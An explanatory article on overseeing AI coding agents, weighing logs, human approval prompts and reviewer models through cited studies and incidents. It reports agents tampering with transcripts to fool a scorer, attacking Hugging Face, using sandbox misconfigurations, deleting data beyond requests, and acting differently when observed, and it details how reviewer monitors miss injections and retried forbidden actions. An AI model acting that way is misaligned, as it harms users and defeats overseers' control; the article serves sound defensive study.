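Some evidence suggests that models respond to an audience. During training in February 2026, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Later, when researchers questioned the model from the malicious-package incident about possible harm, it admitted it more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answers. In both cases the model changed what it wrote for a reader, but neither case shows a model refraining from an action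 because of a log.

OpenAI's July incident is closer to a test of deterrence, and being recorded did not stop the agents. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer because they were trying to get past this check. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so believing in it seems to have been enough to make the agents behave worse.

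A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic recreated the malicious-package scenario on a simulated internet and ran it 150 times with the same model, Claude Mythos 5. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it treated the situation as at least partly fake in its reasoning. Anthropic cautions that the situation really was fake, and that the program running the test was actively trying to provoke bad behavior.

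None of this comes from an experiment that gave agents the same tasks with and without a notice that someone would read the log. Such an experiment might well find an effect, but the notice would still be text in the model's context, with the same weaknesses as any other instruction, and its effect would depend on what the model believed about the reader. An agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to read the log could act differently once it concludes that nobody will, and tests that it recognizes as tests would not reveal this.

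### What prevention can't provide

A log can show an agent using a route that a barrier's designers did not think of. When Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise outside the sandbox, so no damage had drawn attention to them. A log could likewise show the support agent's administrator that the agent has been deleting test records through a maintenance service that nobody had listed as a route.

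Logs also help establish who was responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and the address of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. Neither company could easily have made the connection from its records alone.

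Outsiders can only check such an account if they can see the records. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a September 2 letter to Anthropic that because the company was withholding the logs, nobody outside it could assess its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations and who was responsible for reviewing them. Any company that keeps logs should be able to name the person responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic later published the transcript of the malicious-package incident and gave METR access to the other transcripts.

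Transcripts are weaker evidence of why a model acted. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what they wrote.

Finally, past failures provide realistic tests for other controls. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, this time with a new monitor that can pause the session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. A monitor will often do better on the incidents that prompted its design than on new ones, so a company should also test it on recorded cases that its designers haven't seen.

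### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will make logging compulsory for some agents, but the requirement does not apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists record-keeping among the duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

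These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An amendment that took effect on July 27 moved that date to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into products, the law firm VdA gives a date of August 2, 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to document and report serious incidents, but that duty doesn't require companies to log the actions of agents they merely use.

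An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the 2027 rules, but one that answers questions about orders probably would not. Either way, six months is a short time to keep a log. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted its records after six months would have had none left from January.

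## What a person's approval is worth

A log helps only after the agent has acted, whereas an approval step makes the action wait until someone allows it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the action can run without approval and whether the approver judges it correctly:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that has to wait for approval × share of those that the approver refuses.

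Suppose the support agent can only request deletions. A separate service holds the only credential that can delete records, and it acts only after an employee presses a button. The wait for approval is structural, because the agent can't delete anything itself. But if the employee refuses only one bad deletion in five, the other four go through. Yue's inbox agent failed to wait at all, because its only restraint was a written instruction.

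An administrator can establish the first share by inspecting the system. The second depends on people, and it can be very low.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review the permission prompts of Claude Code, its coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

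Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer model, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

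Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of attempting a harmful action on each of 1,000 independent tasks. Without review, the chance that it carries out at least one is 63%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions lowers that chance to 58%, and one who catches 89% lowers it to about 10%.

With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The larger doubt is whether the figure applies to real work. The code wasn't the testers' own and the harm wasn't real, so they had less to lose than a developer working on a live project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

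Anthropic was also promoting the alternative, a reviewer model, and made it the default for many customers a week later. Its comparison counts only missed dangers, which favors any reviewer that blocks too much. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he accepts that constant approval prompts don't lead to safe behavior.

### Attention when danger is rare

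Other studies found that people catch more than this but still miss many threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of a browser game made 409,000 decisions, over more than 40,000 runs, to approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Ganglani (2026), in *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls*, reports that players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but around a third of those that stole data or misused credentials.

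In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work. They had 36 programmers review code written by an agent, some of which had defects that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects.

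| Study | How common the problems were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt in each session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About a third of commands | About 67% |

People caught a larger share of problems where problems were more common. The tasks differ too much to prove that frequency is the cause, but the pattern fits research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned to expect the next one to be harmless too. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than in the game, so people in an office would probably catch a smaller share of them than the players did.

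Reviewers can't easily tell when their attention has slipped. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small.

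Long use of agents may also weaken the skills that reviewing requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that agents degrade the human oversight their safety depends on. They want developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as agents' capabilities.

### Approvals in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A rate this high could come from careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they do object when a decision seems worth making. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, since they may prefer another approach.

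Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer model.

Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two groups in this comparison. People may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. Sessions with manual approval could then contain more serious harm even if approval worked well.

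The percentages also leave out every session that wasn't flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the reviewer model. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all sessions with the reviewer model, reversing the order of the published percentages. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. A fair test would assign the two modes at random and grade a random sample of all sessions.

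### Users who switch the check off

An approver can refuse an action only if a prompt appears. In June 2026, 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Among users, 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control a computer).

Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules about as broad, such as allowing any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files or send data to another server.

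If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, the lack of checks in 25% of sessions would by itself reduce the share of those commands that people stop from 13.6% to about 10%.

People seem more likely to stop approving each action as they gain experience. The newsletter Resilient Cyber summarizes earlier Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. Someone watching can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but can't reliably interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

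Switching off approval prompts is often reasonable when there are too many of them. When Yan's participants had to approve everything, they spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, 200 prompts take 27 minutes, and by the end a tired reviewer may be catching one dangerous command in 20. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." The prompts also protect very little if the agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the code and can't reach valuable credentials.

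For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software shouldn't treat it as lasting permission.

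Automatic approval also removes the prompt for the rare command that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

#### Defaults and administrator settings

Better defaults give people less reason to remove the check. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent can read freely and edit files in the user's project without asking. It needs confirmation before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, including to its own configuration. This removes most routine prompts while protecting the settings that determine when the agent must ask.

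Administrators can also set Claude Code's starting mode for a whole organization, or turn the reviewer model off. But users can normally change modes with a keystroke. To keep the check in place, an administrator has to forbid the mode that skips it and any overly broad rules, and store those restrictions where neither the employee nor the agent can edit them. When the reviewer model is active, Claude Code ignores rules as broad as the one for Python.

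Enforcing the approval outside the agent's software is safer still. If the service that deletes customer records requires an employee's approval, deletions will wait for that approval even if the employee switches off every prompt on their own computer.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

The low catch rate after 50 prompts is a good reason to ask people less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. That would reduce 200 decisions to 20. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every tool call when working on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, requires approval before an agent messages anyone. These cases come from Anthropic's own customer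 stories, which show which decisions people want to keep but don't measure how well they make them.

Yan's experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts may bring only modest gains. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, while people who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6%.

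When participants had to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. They made so few decisions that fatigue probably wasn't the main problem. Some may have wanted the extra help. A prompt could make the choice clearer by showing the original request and stating that the proposed action wasn't part of it.

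A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, so this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison less certain. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, which is a reason to decide in advance whenever the answer should always be no.

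### Plans instead of single commands

Reviewing a plan lets a person correct the agent before it acts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents that operate websites as a person would, and compared four ways of doing so. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on plans, but these strategies did less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. Plan review seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions, so a dangerous step still needs its own check.

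A sensible plan can also hide mistakes in how the agent carries it out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified doing so by saying the process looked reasonable. Approving a plan should therefore permit only the actions in it. For example, if the support agent's plan is to merge two duplicate records, the software can allow that merge and ask for approval again if the agent tries to delete a third record.

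People may also find checks during a task less burdensome than one check at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), 81% of 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmations, and tasks took 13.54% less time because people could correct errors before the agent built on them. These results don't show how many dangerous actions people would catch, but people are less likely to switch off a check that saves them time.

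### Showing the real effect

Permission prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

A useful preview of the support agent's action might read "permanently delete 4,812 customer records from production". The service could produce it by counting the matching rows without deleting them. At PocketOS, a preview that named the production environment would have contradicted the agent's guess that the deletion affected only staging. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and dry runs where possible, and confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope.

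The preview should come from the system that will carry out the action, because the agent's own description can be wrong. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

Some evidence suggests that a concrete view of the changes helps people approve actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Those who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This is only an association in self-reported behavior. General care with code didn't carry over to approvals in the same way. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type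 of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

A clearer display can also create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Designers should test how many bad actions people refuse when shown a preview, because people may like a display that doesn't help them.

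### A second approver

A company can require two people to approve rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a whole production database. If each independently catches 80% of bad requests, together they catch 96%. But if each catches only 13.6%, together they catch about 25%, so a second tired reviewer adds little protection.

The second person may also trust the first, so it makes sense to hide the first person's answer until the second has decided. The system that performs the deletion should require approval from two separate accounts, so one person can't supply both. None of these studies tested a second human approver, so the expected benefit is based mainly on the arithmetic and on how independent the two people are.

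### Testing the reviewers

Warning staff about past incidents probably isn't enough to make them careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of an incident or risky practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents, though knowing about incidents may not cause carelessness.

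Feedback on people's own mistakes may work better. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results halfway through the study, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the improvement, and the programmers' confidence was no better calibrated afterward.

A company could test its reviewers and give them feedback by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that can't run, then telling them whether they caught it. Fifty such requests would be enough to distinguish a team that catches 10% of them from one that catches 80%. They should appear unannounced among ordinary requests, because a test that reviewers expect measures how well they review when they are looking for danger.

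## What a second agent's approval is worth

A second model can review an agent's actions in place of a person. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the reviewer model's refusal rate stayed flat. Claude Code uses a reviewer model in auto mode, which is now the default for interactive terminal sessions. OpenAI offers a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. As with a human approver, the protection depends on which actions need approval and how often the reviewer judges them correctly.

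### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the programmer's own computer and some on a server that the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches, then issues a command to delete every matching one on the server. Anthropic describes a case like this from its log of its own agents' misbehavior. In auto mode, each tool call goes through up to four steps:

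1. Claude Code compares the call with fixed rules that the user or an administrator has written. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, calls that only read information run without review, and so do most edits to files inside the project. People can inspect and undo those edits with version control.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer model, which first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no to whether to block the call, under an instruction to err toward blocking.
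4. If the filter flags the call, the model receives the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

Listing the branches only reads information, so it runs immediately. The deletion goes to the reviewer, which should block it because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

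Most calls pass the fast filter, so the slower reasoning adds time and cost only to the few that don't. Anthropic published these accuracy figures in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

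The second stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged. It therefore removes false alarms at the price of more misses.

### What the reviewer doesn't read

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might convince the reviewer that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes tool results, because they can contain injected instructions.

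When Anthropic put the explanations and tool results back, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

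The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. An injected instruction then has to get past the probe, get the agent to follow it, and produce a call that the reviewer considers consistent with the user's request.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, its instructions take the place of the user's request. Everything in those instructions would look authorized to a reviewer watching only the second agent. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts and reviews the second agent's work when it finishes.

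### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually retries once and the session continues. But every retry gives the reviewer another chance to miss a forbidden action. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that tried the same forbidden action three times would have a 43% chance of getting it through.

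Auto mode limits this by pausing after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, if an unattended run had nobody to ask, Claude Code ended it at the limit. Anthropic says that under the current rules, the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. That is more convenient for overnight jobs, but it seems a weaker safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to get the same result.

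When the reviewer gives no usable verdict, for example because its response arrives garbled, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and cuts off its network access. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. When Codex needs more access, such as a network connection or a file elsewhere on the computer, it must ask permission. Under Auto-review, a second agent instead of the user decides whether to approve the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

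OpenAI's reviewer receives more than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can occasionally look something up. It could check where a canceled job's number came from, but it can also see the agent's arguments and any injected text. Codex interrupts the agent after the reviewer refuses three times in a row, or ten times in the last 50 reviews.

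*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Auto-review judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests. OpenAI estimates that auto-review reduces interruptions roughly 200-fold overall.

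Those figures show how convenient Auto-review is, but not how many of the 713 approved actions it should have refused. OpenAI used synthetic cases to test how often it refuses dangerous actions, because such actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. Auto-review scored 96.1% in a third test, but rejecting a single action anywhere in a harmful run counted as a success. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests.

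Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% only approximates the false-alarm rate, since users approve some things they shouldn't.

### Seventeen dangerous actions in 100,000

To see what such percentages mean in practice, suppose that agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer with auto mode's March rates, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, would sort them like this:

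| | Blocked | Allowed to run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,500 |

Only about one in six of the blocked actions is dangerous. The false-alarm rate is tiny, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so false alarms still outnumber the dangerous actions. Anyone checking the blocked actions will mostly find harmless ones and may conclude that the reviewer is too strict, even though the reviewer has let 17 dangerous actions run.

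The fast filter alone would have let about seven dangerous actions run, but it would have blocked about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 of those false alarms and lets about ten more dangerous actions through. This is a good trade if those ten actions delete files that someone can restore, but not if any of them destroys a company's only copy of its data.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence for auto mode. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block, so most of the blocks at Gusto could be false alarms.

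The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to recognize.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

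*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

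This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the reviewer. They were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows at the second step. In this test, agents often edited a file to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. The miss rate reached 92.9% in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and records.

The reviewer also performed badly on the 160 actions it did judge, missing 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocking 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Both errors are hard to avoid when a request is vague, because the reviewer has to guess what the user would have allowed.

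The 81% and 17% miss rates come from different kinds of requests. Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and were clear enough for somebody to object to. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". A company can't assume that either figure is its own miss rate. If its employees give short, loose instructions about shared infrastructure, its rate is probably well above 17%.

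### Later attacks on both reviewers

Anthropic has changed the reviewer since those tests. For two weeks, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on the shared attacks and on a set Anthropic never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

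On the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. So the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against auto mode failed. This result shows very little about the reviewer, because the models were already resisting nearly every attack without it. With all permission checks off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be less than one success in 720 attempts.

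The test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because more attacks got through. They succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Full access also removes the sandbox, so some of the difference may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

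### What the command doesn't show

A reviewer can also fail because the danger isn't in the text it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. Depending on a settings file in the project, the command may delete only files that the next build will recreate, or it may delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command sees the same text in both cases.

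To test this, they built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, each paired with a task where the tool is harmless. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With no approval, a similar agent caused harm in 71.6%, so reviewing the commands made little difference. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on other companies' models, so Anthropic's own reviewer might do better or worse.

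Their alternative, Caper, lets the command run before anyone approves it. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox and cuts off its network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A reviewer model reads a short report of these effects along with the user's request.
4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

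When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same models, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks covering a wider range of harms, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

The report of effects also cut the share of harmless twins that Caper's reviewer blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. Without the report, the reviewer apparently couldn't rule out that they were dangerous. Asking the model to predict a command's effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

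Running a command in a sandbox first is safe only if all its effects stay there, because restoring the copy can't undo a sent email or a payment. A tool might also behave differently the next time it runs, and neither benchmark included attackers who knew about Caper and adapted to it. Still, for commands that change only local files, this looks like the most promising improvement to reviewer models so far.

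### Permission for calls the agent never made

Most tests count what happened during a run, so they miss any harmful action that the reviewer would have allowed but the agent didn't propose. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests those actions directly. In one task, a user wants an assistant to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. *Ajar* presents the defense being tested with that update and many unnecessary calls, such as checking the account balance or redirecting another payment to a stranger. It weights each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, so an irreversible transfer counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary read.

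By this measure, auto mode left 30% of the unneeded privilege open, compared with 8% to 11% for the other four defenses using the same model. A simple list of permitted tool names, with no check on the arguments, left 36% open. But auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls, between four and eight out of 316, whereas CaMeL refused 102. Agents completed 89.0% of their ordinary tasks with auto mode and 92.4% without it.

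The result may be partly explained by the tasks, since Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for coding and Ajar tests banking, travel and office work. The result also fits auto mode's design. Auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous, while least privilege means refusing anything the task doesn't need, and most unneeded actions aren't dangerous enough to be blocked.

#### Writing better rules for the reviewer

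The wording of the reviewer's policy can matter as much as the choice of model. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested two general models and 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of writing text, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. The models judged each call against rules such as "permanently deletes data". When each rule was a single sentence, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Every action was checked against 23 rules, so even a few false alarms per rule added up.

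Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. With these, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77. Better rules reduced both missed hazards and needless interruptions, whereas making a reviewer stricter or more lenient usually reduces one but increases the other. The improvement mostly carried over to 16 new scenarios, where Jev detected 95.6% of hazards.

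Beno works for a company that makes this kind of policy engine. Some of the test calls contained instructions aimed at the model, but Beno doesn't claim to have shown that the models can withstand deliberate attacks. Reviewers also can't judge the part of a command they never receive. When Beno cut very long actions short, ten models that had detected every hazard in the full versions detected only 65.2%, though this test had just 20 actions.

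### Mistaking a vague remark for consent

When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses in March, it found that the reviewer had usually recognized the danger but wrongly believed that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the team's code, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The reviewer recognized the force-push as destructive but took the remark as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one.

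Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The reviewer has to give some weight to users' consent, because otherwise it would block a programmer who really had asked for a force-push. In Ajar's tests, the researchers normally put the instruction to make each call in the system prompt. When they moved it to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Auto mode can't protect users from their own explicit requests and, except in a few cases, isn't meant to.

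The current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite, and the approval normally covers only one action. The reviewer also treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But it finds that remark by rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, as happened with Yue's instruction to wait.

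Anthropic lets administrators write "hard deny" rules, which block certain actions whatever the user has said. By default, they cover sending sensitive data outside the company. The reviewer usually recognized the danger in the actions it wrongly allowed, so rules that disregard the user's consent should prevent many of these errors. Some will remain, because a model still has to decide whether an action falls under a rule.

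### Shared blind spots

An agent that proposes an action has in effect already judged it acceptable. A reviewer prevents harm only when it disagrees, which is less likely if the two models share blind spots. Auto mode's default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, which usually reviews another Claude model, and Auto-review launched with an OpenAI model reviewing OpenAI's own agent.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. When one model graded others, it gave weaker models too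 much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

A reviewing agent that uses another company's model may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

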